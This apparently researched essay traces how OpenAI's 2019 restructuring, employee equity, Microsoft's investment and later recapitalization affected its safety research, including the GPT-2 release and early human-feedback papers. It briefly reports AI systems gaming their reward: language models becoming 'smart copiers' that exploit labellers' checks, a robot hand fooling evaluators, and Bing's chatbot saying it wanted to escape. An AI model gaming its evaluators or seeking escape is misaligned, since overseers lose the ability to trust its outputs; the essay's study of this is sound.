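The largest personal change for safety researchers was that they could now own part of the company whose systems they were supposed to check. In 2015 Altman had wanted researchers' financial upside to be "uncorrelated to what they build", but OpenAI LP offered its staff "startup-like equity" in OpenAI itself.

Suppose a hypothetical researcher is entitled to 0.01% of OpenAI LP's payouts and thinks a system needs more testing. If the delay would reduce total payouts by $1 billion, recommending it would cost the researcher $100,000. In 2018, the same recommendation would have cost the researcher nothing directly. The researcher has signed a document accepting that the Charter comes first, which presumably makes it hard to sue over the loss but doesn't reduce it.

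This does not prove that anyone held back a warning, and equity probably also helped safety research in some ways. OpenAI's rivals paid partly in stock, so a safety team that could offer equity would find it easier to hire.

| | Before March 2019 | After March 2019 | Is the change documented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | OpenAI Nonprofit | OpenAI LP | Yes, safety was one of its three main areas |
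| Pay | Salary, with bonuses in cash or Y Combinator stock for early recruits | Salary, with OpenAI equity also available | Yes in general, but not the amounts for safety staff |
| Stake in OpenAI's value | None | A capped share of returns | Yes, but not the size of employees' caps |
| Who could cut the safety budget | Managers and the board, with pressure from large donors | Managers and the same board, with pressure from investors | The pressure from investors is inferred |
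| What researchers could publish | Less over time, for safety and security reasons, under the Charter | The same, with more reason to protect valuable findings | The added reason is inferred |
| Who could overrule managers | OpenAI Nonprofit's board | The same board, with stakeholders barred from some votes | Yes |

OpenAI did not promise safety research a fixed budget or share of spending in either the announcement or the Charter. Before and after March 2019, the safety team's funding depended on how much managers and directors valued its work.

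Investors could not remove those directors, but OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars more, and an investor who thought it was spending too much on safety could decline to invest again. Musk had used much the same power as a donor when, by OpenAI's account, he withheld money in 2017. So OpenAI depended on a few rich funders both before and after the restructuring. But a donor such as Open Philanthropy could give money because it wanted safety research, whereas most investors would presumably want to know how the research affected their returns.

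Of the items in the table, publication has the least evidence of change. OpenAI announced no new rule about publishing, and it had already held back the full version of GPT-2 a month before the restructuring, while it was still a charity. It also had no obvious commercial reason to keep work like debate and iterated amplification secret. A company with investors has more to lose by giving away a valuable method, but these methods had little value to a competitor in 2019.

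### "Our day-to-day work is not changing"

OpenAI said the new structure would barely affect its researchers. "Our day-to-day work is not changing," Brockman and Sutskever wrote, although they also said OpenAI LP would continue the research "at increased pace and scale". The partnership employed around 100 people in capabilities, safety and policy. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told TechCrunch that the same people had worked together for some time and that "this isn't much of a shift internally".

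OpenAI also said it would focus exclusively on new technology and not make commercial products. It hoped to work out how to earn a return "only once we've created safe AGI". If it had kept to this plan, OpenAI would have had investors but no customers, and nobody could have asked its safety researchers to spend time making a product more pleasant to use.

OpenAI did not keep to this plan for long. Four months later it had agreed to make Microsoft its preferred partner for commercialising technology short of AGI, and Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any of it. OpenAI released its first product in June 2020. Calling this a broken promise goes slightly too far, because OpenAI had described the plan as a hope and said it wanted flexibility. Still, someone who joined the safety team in March 2019 expecting years of work without products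 would have been proved wrong within fifteen months.

Clark also said OpenAI had been talking to "everyone involved for more than a year" about the change. If he meant the staff, the safety researchers knew about the plan by early March 2018, before they published the debate paper in May. That would weaken the paper as evidence against the investor version of the commercial explanation. But "everyone involved" could also mean only directors, senior managers and possible investors.

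There is some independent evidence that the staff discussed the restructuring. The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan wrote *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* the day after the announcement and published it in 2020. He gathered from tweets by current and former employees that there had been a lot of internal discussion. Everyone who spoke publicly was cautiously supportive, but he warned that this was a biased sample, since employees who disliked the change had good reasons not to tweet about it.

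### What people made of it in 2019

Charity specialists were unimpressed by the rule that some directors could hold a stake, which Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) mocked as "partial inurement". Inurement is the legal term for insiders benefiting from a charity's income, which the nondistribution constraint forbids. The criticism is fair as a comment on the spirit of the arrangement but less fair as a comment on the law, because the directors' stakes were in OpenAI LP, and a charity may own a business that pays its investors.

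TechCrunch reported that some people thought the returns were "limited" in name only, since $10 million could become $1 billion before the cap applied. It predicted that OpenAI would keep publishing important work, but that readers would be "much more justified in attributing a profit motive to it". The point about motive is right for research that OpenAI began after March 2019. It is much weaker for the older projects that the same people brought into OpenAI LP, since a new employer can't change why someone started a project two years earlier.

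Irpan wrote that critics feared OpenAI would abandon its new structure as it had the old one. It might raise the cap on investors' returns from 100 times their investment to 1,000 times, or the minority of directors with financial stakes might use their wealth to sway the others. By his account, the restructuring's defenders mostly believed that AGI might come soon. They saw taking investment as a necessary evil because OpenAI would need a great deal of money to have any influence over AGI.

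His own reaction was "ehhhhhhhhh, okay". He thought OpenAI was behaving like people who sincerely expected AGI soon, and he trusted a company that already had an AGI safety team more than one without. He also pointed out that companies have a selfish reason to care about catastrophes: "You can't make money if you're dead." This is true, but it only partly answers the worry about profit. OpenAI's investors and staff would keep the returns from a risky system but share the danger with everyone else, so each investor could find a risk worth taking that the public would not.

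Other defenders, in online discussions of AI safety, considered the cap one of the less important safeguards. They cared more that the board controlled decisions and that investors did not choose its members. They accepted that adding a profit motive is dangerous by default, but thought OpenAI had prepared for it reasonably well. Some also argued that the partnership made OpenAI much less likely to become an ordinary for-profit company later.

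They were right to care more about control than about the cap. The cap could influence investors only when they expected very large profits, whereas a board could stop a dangerous release at any time and for any reason. But board control protects safety researchers only if directors are willing to use it and able to enforce their decisions. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he was back within days. The argument that the partnership would keep OpenAI from becoming a more ordinary company has held up less well, because OpenAI gave up the cap six and a half years after adopting it.

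### What happened to the cap

The cap began to change well before OpenAI removed it. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now", apparently for new investors. The post also cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would exceed 1,000-fold in thirteen years. If these reports are accurate, OpenAI had already planned for something close to what Irpan feared, though his fear had looked a little paranoid in 2019.

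OpenAI's leaders then decided to abolish the cap. In December 2024 they published a plan for a public benefit corporation, when the old structure was hindering fundraising, as Fortune (2024) reported. The first version of the plan would have ended OpenAI Nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI dropped that part after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

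OpenAI completed its recapitalization on 28 October 2025. OpenAI Nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which still appoints the company's directors, and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC. Everyone with equity now owns the same ordinary stock, with no cap on returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% at closing, worth about $130 billion, with a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

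Altman said that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did, because many companies might now build AGI. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* (2025), an article in a newsletter about AI and capitalism, objected that a cap matters only if a company does extremely well. If OpenAI's investors no longer expected to reach the cap, they had little reason to fight to remove it.

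Obsolete's objection is persuasive, and the investors' behaviour supports it. Half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on the restructuring and the lifting of the cap, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Advisor Perspectives (2025) pointed out that early investors had even more to gain than SoftBank because they had bought in when OpenAI was worth far less. The Foundation's 26% stake implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in October 2025. At that valuation, the hypothetical investor with a $1 billion cap would have had a strong interest in removing the cap.

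Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, disagreed that the cap had to be removed. Obsolete quotes him as arguing that a 100-fold limit "does not really constrain" OpenAI's ability to raise money. SoftBank's condition is evidence against his view, but it isn't decisive, because an investor who can get better terms by asking will ask, even if it would have invested on the old ones.

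The earlier example shows how the change affects safety. The investor preferred a certain $100 billion to an even chance of $300 billion or nothing when returns were capped, but prefers the gamble once the cap is gone. The same is true of a safety researcher who owns stock, to the extent that money influences the researcher's judgment.

### What insiders' stakes became worth

Brockman's stake of nearly $30 billion, which he disclosed at the 2026 trial, shows how large the financial incentives had become by then. He had invested no money of his own, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, so his share was about 3.5%. If delaying a release lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, he would lose about $300 million on paper. Brockman testified that the original mission had not changed (SiliconANGLE, 2026),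 and he had an obvious interest in the jury believing this.

Sutskever put his OpenAI stake at roughly $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). He also testified that it had been worth about $5 billion six months earlier, in November 2025, according to the radio station 97.9 WEVE.

Brockman and Sutskever gave these figures under oath, and Musk's lawyers had good reason to check them. The figures are good evidence about the founders, but they don't show what a typical safety researcher owned or whether owning it affected anyone's work. The two men are relevant here mainly because they helped decide how many safety researchers OpenAI hired. In 2017 they made those decisions with no stake in OpenAI, though they hoped for one. After 2019, people in their position could become billionaires if the company grew fast enough.

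### The attorneys general and the safety committee

The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to remove its profit cap, but they set conditions on how it makes safety decisions. OpenAI signed California's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) the day before it completed the recapitalization, and Delaware announced similar terms.

On safety and security issues, directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if its risks fall within OpenAI's own thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and see the same information as its directors. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees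 to weaken its own control.

In 2019 the Charter took priority over returns in everything OpenAI LP did. Since 2025, directors have had to disregard stockholders' interests only in decisions about safety and security. If they treat a product's launch date as a business matter, they may weigh profits when they set it. But the attorneys general can now go to court to enforce specific written safety commitments, and no outsider had such a clear list to enforce in 2019.

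The committee already had some of these powers before the agreement, through a board decision of September 2024, and under the California terms it "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases. The conditions mostly ensured that the recapitalization would not remove an existing way to stop a model that worried safety researchers. They did not give researchers a right to bring concerns to the committee themselves.

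Critics doubted that the Foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control illusory, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit". Weissman overlooks the board's attempt to do so when it dismissed Altman in 2023, but Altman's quick return suggests Weissman was right that the nonprofit had little control in practice.

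Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the restructuring, welcomed the rule on safety decisions and the committee's power over releases. But he told Obsolete that the Foundation's right to replace the company's directors meant much less when the two boards had the same members apart from Kolter. Another former employee, Todor Markov, thought the outcome was better than he had expected, partly because directors who sit on both boards still owe a legal duty to the mission.

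The attorneys general had foreseen the problem of overlapping boards, and gave OpenAI a year to have at least two directors serving only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its safety committee. He has only a non-voting observer's seat at the company. His appointment appears to satisfy Delaware's condition, but California's wording refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025.

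Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the Italian news report *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026), so he was a safety researcher under both the charity and the capped-profit company. In July 2017 he was one of two people on the safety team and could try to persuade managers but not overrule them. He can now vote to halt a release as a member of the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that the rest of the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

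## What did Microsoft's investment add?

On 22 July 2019, four months after OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it. That was more than a hundred times the $7.9 million OpenAI had spent on cloud computing in 2017, which was roughly a quarter of its expenses (Wieland, 2019). Microsoft became OpenAI's largest investor, its only cloud provider and its main route to paying customers, and each role could affect safety research differently.

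### The agreement of July 2019

The two companies agreed to build supercomputers together on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider. In the announcement from OpenAI (2019), Brockman wrote that the most obvious way to pay for computing was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". Instead, OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them.

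Licensing its models to Microsoft let OpenAI earn money from them while Microsoft dealt with the customers. In theory, OpenAI's researchers could still choose problems without worrying about users' complaints. But Microsoft would pay for a licence only if the technology was useful, so OpenAI now had a commercial reason to build models that Microsoft could sell.

Brockman saw no conflict with OpenAI's founding ideals. He said that licensing was an option, not an obligation, and that OpenAI wouldn't license anything if that went against its mission (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*).

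The contract was less flexible than Brockman's description. According to the January 2026 ruling on FindLaw, it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not open-source that model. If OpenAI was free to choose the model, Brockman's description was nearly accurate. Even so, OpenAI had given up some freedom to publish in exchange for money, which is better evidence of a commercial limit on publishing than anything in OpenAI LP's announced terms.

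### What Microsoft wanted

Microsoft's executives had been unsure whether OpenAI was worth supporting. In August 2017 Altman asked Nadella for computing worth about $300 million at list prices for OpenAI's Dota 2 project. According to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026), the executives were still discussing the company's requests the following January.

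Nadella complained that Microsoft was "just renting/discounting HW" (hardware) and learning nothing that helped its own work. PC Gamer also quotes Scott, the chief technology officer, as "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI". Another executive, Jason Zander, feared that OpenAI would leave for Amazon, criticise Microsoft and then produce a big innovation that helped a competitor. Microsoft turned down the Dota project.

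Only one of the executives quoted in these reports mentioned the dangers of AI. In an email, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, suspected that OpenAI was building game-playing systems partly to help Musk show why people should worry about AI. He had suggested a project on extending human intellect instead, according to the technology news site GeekWire. He was guessing about a game project, not judging OpenAI's safety research. Still, the email doesn't support the idea that talk of danger attracted Microsoft's money.

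Scott testified in May 2026 that his March 2018 email about OpenAI's donors had only asked whether OpenAI had the standing to pursue its commercial plans. He had in mind one donor, his friend Reid Hoffman, who sits on Microsoft's board. Later in 2018, Scott learned over dinner with Altman that Hoffman was himself investing in the for-profit (GeekWire). Scott's explanation suits Microsoft, which was a defendant, but it does not fit the email well, because he had written that "ideologically" he couldn't imagine donors paying for such a thing.

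By June 2019 Microsoft's executives were worried about Google. Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates that he "got very, very worried" when he looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models. He and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, then asked Microsoft's board to approve the $1 billion investment. Scott warned that building a rival programme without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky". He also wanted a "frontier AI workload", a customer so demanding that Microsoft would learn what computers it had to build. Gates disagreed and wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI.

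In public, Microsoft emphasized safety. In its press release, Microsoft (2019) called laying the foundation for safe and trustworthy AI "a critical reason" for the partnership, and Nadella promised to keep "AI safety front and center". OpenAI's concern for safety may have made the deal easier to defend publicly, but the internal documents suggest that Microsoft wanted the technology and a chance to catch up with Google. Musk's lawyers chose many of these documents to support their case, so others may show more interest in safety.

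### A return owed to one large investor

Like any investor, Microsoft could want more safety work to avoid accidents, or less to avoid delays. The strength of either incentive depended partly on how much Microsoft could earn.

OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's cap in 2019. According to the January 2026 ruling, it was $20 billion, or 20 times the investment, well below the 100-fold cap for OpenAI LP's first investors. A lower cap should have given Microsoft less reason to gamble on enormous profits. But Hood wrote in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She seems to have meant the cap on OpenAI LP as a whole, which the ruling puts at more than $250 billion.

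Hood also expected Microsoft to make most of its money from Azure. The cap limited what Microsoft could earn on its investment, but not what OpenAI or its customers might pay for computing. Microsoft could therefore benefit from OpenAI's rapid growth even after its investment had reached the cap, so the cap did little to restrain the largest investor.

There is good evidence that Microsoft's money put pressure on OpenAI to earn revenue. In February 2021, while negotiating for a second investment, Altman told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes that the goal cited most often inside OpenAI in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach it to keep receiving Microsoft's investments. OpenAI responded by hiring more people to sell its technology.

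Murati's evidence is fairly strong, because she wrote the notes at the time and later testified about them in a deposition. It does not show that OpenAI moved anyone from safety to sales, or that Microsoft asked it to. But a manager choosing between a safety project and a feature that customers wanted would have known that only the feature counted towards the next investment.

Microsoft also had approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to OpenAI LP's structure, payments to its partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the consent of limited partners who had contributed most of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any such decision alone. The list doesn't mention research budgets, so Microsoft could not have used these rights to cut the safety team directly.

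Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, testified that the company had never rejected a request for approval. That is limited reassurance, since managers may avoid proposing what they expect an investor to refuse. In notes from an October 2020 meeting, Microsoft executives worried that "we are effectively owning" something, which the judge presumed was OpenAI. Musk's lawyers argued that the approval rights amounted to control, but the court dismissed his claim against Microsoft along with the others, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury decided the case on timing, so it did not settle whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

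### How the cap and the AGI clause disappeared

Microsoft's first agreement gave it no rights to technology that OpenAI developed after reaching AGI, and OpenAI Nonprofit's board would decide when that had happened. This clause excluded from Microsoft's licence the systems that most worried safety researchers. It also gave Microsoft a reason to sell as much as possible before OpenAI reached AGI, and to dispute any claim that it had.

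Later agreements removed both the cap and the clause.

| Agreement | Microsoft's investment | Limit on its return | Microsoft's rights to the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Exclusive licence to one model for a year, nothing after AGI |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Wider commercial rights |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | Wider rights again |
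| October 2025 | Existing investments became stock | None | Rights until 2032, even after AGI |
| April 2026 | None announced | None | Non-exclusive licence until 2032, AGI clause removed |

The profit caps became stricter before they ended, since the 2021 and 2023 limits were six times the investment. But the 2023 limit was set to rise 20% a year, so it would have doubled in about four years.

At the trial, Musk's lawyers emphasized a January 2023 memo in which Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, projected a return of $92 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls this figure a target. It equals the sum of the limits on Microsoft's returns in the first three agreements, so it was the most Microsoft could then earn. The memo is good evidence that Microsoft's directors knew how much the company could gain, but weaker evidence that they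 expected it to gain that much. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero (GeekWire).

In October 2025 Microsoft exchanged its capped claims for a stake of about 27%. NDTV's *Satya Nadella Proud Of OpenAI Investment Amid Elon Musk's Lawsuit* has since estimated that stake at $135 billion. Microsoft's preliminary agreement with OpenAI had given it 32.5%, which SoftBank's investment then diluted. Nadella acknowledged that Microsoft now owned more of the company than the nonprofit did, and said this was because Microsoft had taken a risk (Piedmont Exedra (2026)).

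David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers were paying $1,500 an hour, testified that OpenAI's nonprofit had given up significant value in both the 2023 and 2025 deals without properly assessing what it received in return. Microsoft's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more (Piedmont Exedra). His criticism concerns the price, but the AGI clause may have mattered more to safety researchers, because it limited what Microsoft could sell regardless of how rich the nonprofit became.

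The October 2025 agreement moved the decision about whether OpenAI had built AGI from its board to an independent panel, and let Microsoft keep its rights until 2032 whatever the panel decided. In April 2026 the companies removed the AGI clause, and Microsoft can sell any AGI that OpenAI builds before 2032.

### Depending on one supplier of computers

Access to large computers can help safety research, since some problems appear only in large models. Within six months of the 2019 deal, Microsoft and OpenAI had built a supercomputer, on which OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3. But an organisation with only one supplier can't easily risk offending it, even when safety is at stake.

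Microsoft also came to depend on OpenAI. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computers from its own AI teams. He described this as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". In April 2022 he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had chosen Microsoft's software for its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft then took most of the profit. To avoid this, Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's technology and the right to place 20 of its full-time employees there.

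These rights became important in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. Nadella had said that year, "we have the compute, we have the data, we have everything". Within about a day, Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. It estimated that hiring them and matching the value of their equity would cost about $25 billion.

Hundreds of employees said they would go to Microsoft. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that he changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. The directors could legally dismiss their chief executive, but they could not stop the staff from carrying on the same work at Microsoft, which already had the computers and a licence to the models. Microsoft's position therefore weakened the board control that defenders of OpenAI LP had counted on. Many employees were also loyal to Altman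 and had equity to protect, which weakened the board's control further.

Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors. Nadella opposed Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their links to Microsoft's competitors. He testified that OpenAI's insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it.

Whether OpenAI needed so much computing is debatable. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, agreed at the trial that commercial AI products required it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI's leaders had argued in the Charter that they had to be at the leading edge of AI to influence what happened. If they were right, they had to depend on someone with a great deal of money or computers. Campbell's view implies that they accepted this dependence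 for an ambition that safety did not require.

Microsoft is no longer OpenAI's only computing supplier. OpenAI signed a $38 billion computing deal with Amazon in November 2025, and since April 2026 it has been free to offer its products on any company's cloud. But it has also promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's Azure, so it could hardly ignore Microsoft.

### Bing and the GPT-4 test in India

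A partner that puts models into its own products has reason to want safety work, because its customers will blame it for failures. Microsoft learned this in February 2023, when its Bing chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI "raced to reassure the public". Because everyone could see the failure, it fits the product version of the commercial explanation well.

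The partnership led to more formal safety reviews. In 2021 the companies set up the process for a joint Deployment Safety Board, which would examine powerful models before release. Microsoft says in a statement on its safety policies that the reviews focused on "AI safety and alignment" and that GPT-4 went through one.

Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the safety board's clearance, according to a New Yorker investigation of April 2026 summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The users did not know which model they were using, and OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

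*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, also describes the test as unapproved. It adds that Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. Both accounts rely on insiders, possibly some of the same ones, so they may not be independent.

Microsoft changed its account of whether its tests in India had used GPT-4. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature there since late 2020, "based on earlier models". Its spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the tests had not involved GPT-4. After the New Yorker article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that they had. According to Madhyamam's report of the confirmation, Microsoft did not address the missing clearance.

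A search-engine test in one country probably did little harm by itself, since GPT-4 was far from being able to escape human control. The precedent is more worrying. If a partner in a hurry can skip a safety review, the reviewers can only give advice, and a partner could also skip the review of a more dangerous model.

The episode suggests that OpenAI's safety staff had less influence when another company also had the model and wanted to release it, an effect that OpenAI's research papers alone would not show. It is poor evidence that the staff cared less about safety after Microsoft invested, because OpenAI reportedly opposed the test.

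## Did the safety research itself change after 2019?

After March 2019 OpenAI's best-known safety research moved from video games and simulated robots to language models, and by early 2022 OpenAI was using the results in a product. Its researchers also kept publishing safety work that nobody could have sold. There is no reliable count of OpenAI's safety research by year, so we can't say whether the total rose or fell. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built while it was still a charity, is a more likely cause of the shift to language models than OpenAI's new investors, though the cause is harder to establish than the shift itself.

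### Counting papers

Riedel and Deibel compiled the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* to help donors compare organisations that work on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They tried to find every formal paper on the subject that 17 organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, produced from 2016 to 2020.

Formal papers included journal articles, books and unreviewed preprints, but not blog posts. A paper counted only if it was meant for researchers and had substantial content on safety. Riedel and Deibel left out any paper that its authors would probably have written even if they had not been worried about transformative AI. They split credit for each paper equally among the organisations that employed its authors or funded the work. They also separated technical research from work on policy and forecasting.

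| Technical safety research counted | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 |
| Formal papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 |
| With blog posts and other web pages included | 125 | 161 |

Technical safety research fell by almost a third, fell by about a tenth or rose by more than a quarter, depending on the rule. Most of 2019 came after the restructuring, so none of these rows compares the charity with the company.

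Riedel and Deibel saw the fall in formal papers at OpenAI, DeepMind, CHAI in Berkeley and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. DeepMind belonged to Google and the last two were university centres, so OpenAI's new ownership probably did not cause the fall. The pandemic and delays in reporting recent papers may have contributed, but neither explains why policy research did not fall as well. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall, and this put them off charting any single organisation over time.

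*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* uses motive as a criterion for including papers, which makes it a poor tool for studying motive. A count limited to papers that arose from worry about AI can't prove that worry produced them. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy, Riedel explained that "motivation" referred to whether a topic was unusually likely to help with safety, not to the researchers' altruism. That removes some of the circularity, but classifying the papers that matter most here still requires judgment, since a paper on training a language model to write better summaries could count as safety research or as ordinary machine learning.

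Riedel thought the database was probably inconsistent about OpenAI, DeepMind and CHAI, because each does some safety research and a lot of other work. One commenter argued that applying the rule strictly would mean removing about half of DeepMind's papers, and Riedel agreed about most of them. We can't use a count that could change this much after one conversation to detect a modest change at OpenAI.

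### GPT-2, withheld by a charity and released by a company

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, less than four weeks before it announced OpenAI LP. GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text, and it can write several plausible paragraphs by repeating this step. OpenAI published a small version but withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. It warned that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce spam and abuse in bulk.

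Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was grandstanding. They complained that it had exaggerated the danger, that outsiders couldn't check its results, and that calling a model too dangerous to publish was sure to attract press coverage. The last complaint is hard to dismiss because OpenAI's leaders had been planning OpenAI LP for months and were about to ask investors for money, so the attention was useful to them.

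But if publicity was the only aim, OpenAI had achieved it within days, and its staff still spent the next nine months on a staged release. They published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November, after Microsoft had invested. Between stages, OpenAI and outside partners looked for misuse and tested how convincing the models' text was.

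In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full GPT-2 model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the version released in August. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused the published versions.

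This result can't settle the argument. OpenAI should have found little misuse if the critics were right that GPT-2 was fairly harmless, but also if the danger was real and the smaller versions were too weak to be worth misusing. Publishing the full model in February would have separated these possibilities, but OpenAI didn't do that.

Meanwhile, other people were building their own copies. Researchers from OpenAI and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity that studies AI safety, persuaded one outsider not to publish his. Two researchers from Brown University published theirs in August. By November, a determined competitor could already get what OpenAI was giving away.

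The order of events is some evidence against the view that investors made OpenAI secretive, because OpenAI withheld GPT-2 while it was a nonprofit and released it after becoming a capped-profit company. A critic can reply that the nonprofit was already preparing for investors, and that by November the model was dated, had public copies and had little commercial value left. Both points are fair, and they make the episode weaker evidence both for and against the commercial explanation.

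OpenAI's safety reason for withholding GPT-2 in February 2019 is easier to believe than the one it gave for GPT-3, because it was not selling GPT-2. In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 without publishing the model. It gave three reasons: sales would pay for research, the model was too large for most people to run, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused it. Keeping GPT-3 private served both safety and revenue, so we can learn little from the decision about which mattered more.

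### Human feedback moves to language

Learning from human preferences is the clearest line of research that continued through the restructuring. OpenAI and DeepMind had tried the technique on Atari games and simulated robots in 2017. In September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Three of the paper's eight authors, Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown, had worked on the 2017 paper, and a fourth, Irving, had led the debate paper.

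The model had four tasks. In two, it continued a passage from a book, either in a cheerful tone or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarised news articles or Reddit posts. Hired labellers saw four attempts at a time and picked the best, and a reward predictor learned from their choices.

Language brought a new difficulty. A model that chases predicted reward can drift into nonsense that the predictor happens to rate highly, much as OpenAI's boat found a lagoon full of points. Ziegler and colleagues therefore charged the model for straying from the original GPT-2. For each piece of text, the reward was

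R = r − β × log(π / ρ)

Here r is the predicted reward, π is the probability that the model being trained gives to the text, ρ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets the size of the penalty for departing from the original model. Suppose the original model would write a sentence once in 1,000 attempts, and the new one writes it once in 10. The ratio is 100 and its natural logarithm is about 4.6, so with β at 0.1, a penalty of 0.46 is subtracted from the reward. Training will favour the sentence this strongly only if its predicted reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty. If both models are equally likely to write the sentence, the logarithm is zero and there is no penalty.

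The method worked well for style. After the model was trained on only 5,000 human choices per task, labellers preferred its writing to the original model's 88% of the time on the cheerfulness task and 86% on the description task. Increasing the number of choices to 20,000 made almost no difference.

The summaries were less impressive. After training on 60,000 human choices, the models had become what the researchers called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the article and skipped irrelevant openings. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones people had written, but not to the article's first three sentences. Copying is an easy way to avoid errors, and some labellers apparently checked for it as a quick test of accuracy. The models may have learned to exploit this shortcut, much as the 2017 robot hand had fooled its evaluators.

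A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried again with larger models and much closer supervision of the labellers. They wrote detailed instructions, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Six of the nine authors had worked on the 2019 paper, and Christiano led the team.

| | September 2019 | September 2020 |
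|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 with 774 million parameters | GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Summaries judged | Best of four | Better of two |
| Human choices used for summaries | 60,000 | 64,832 |
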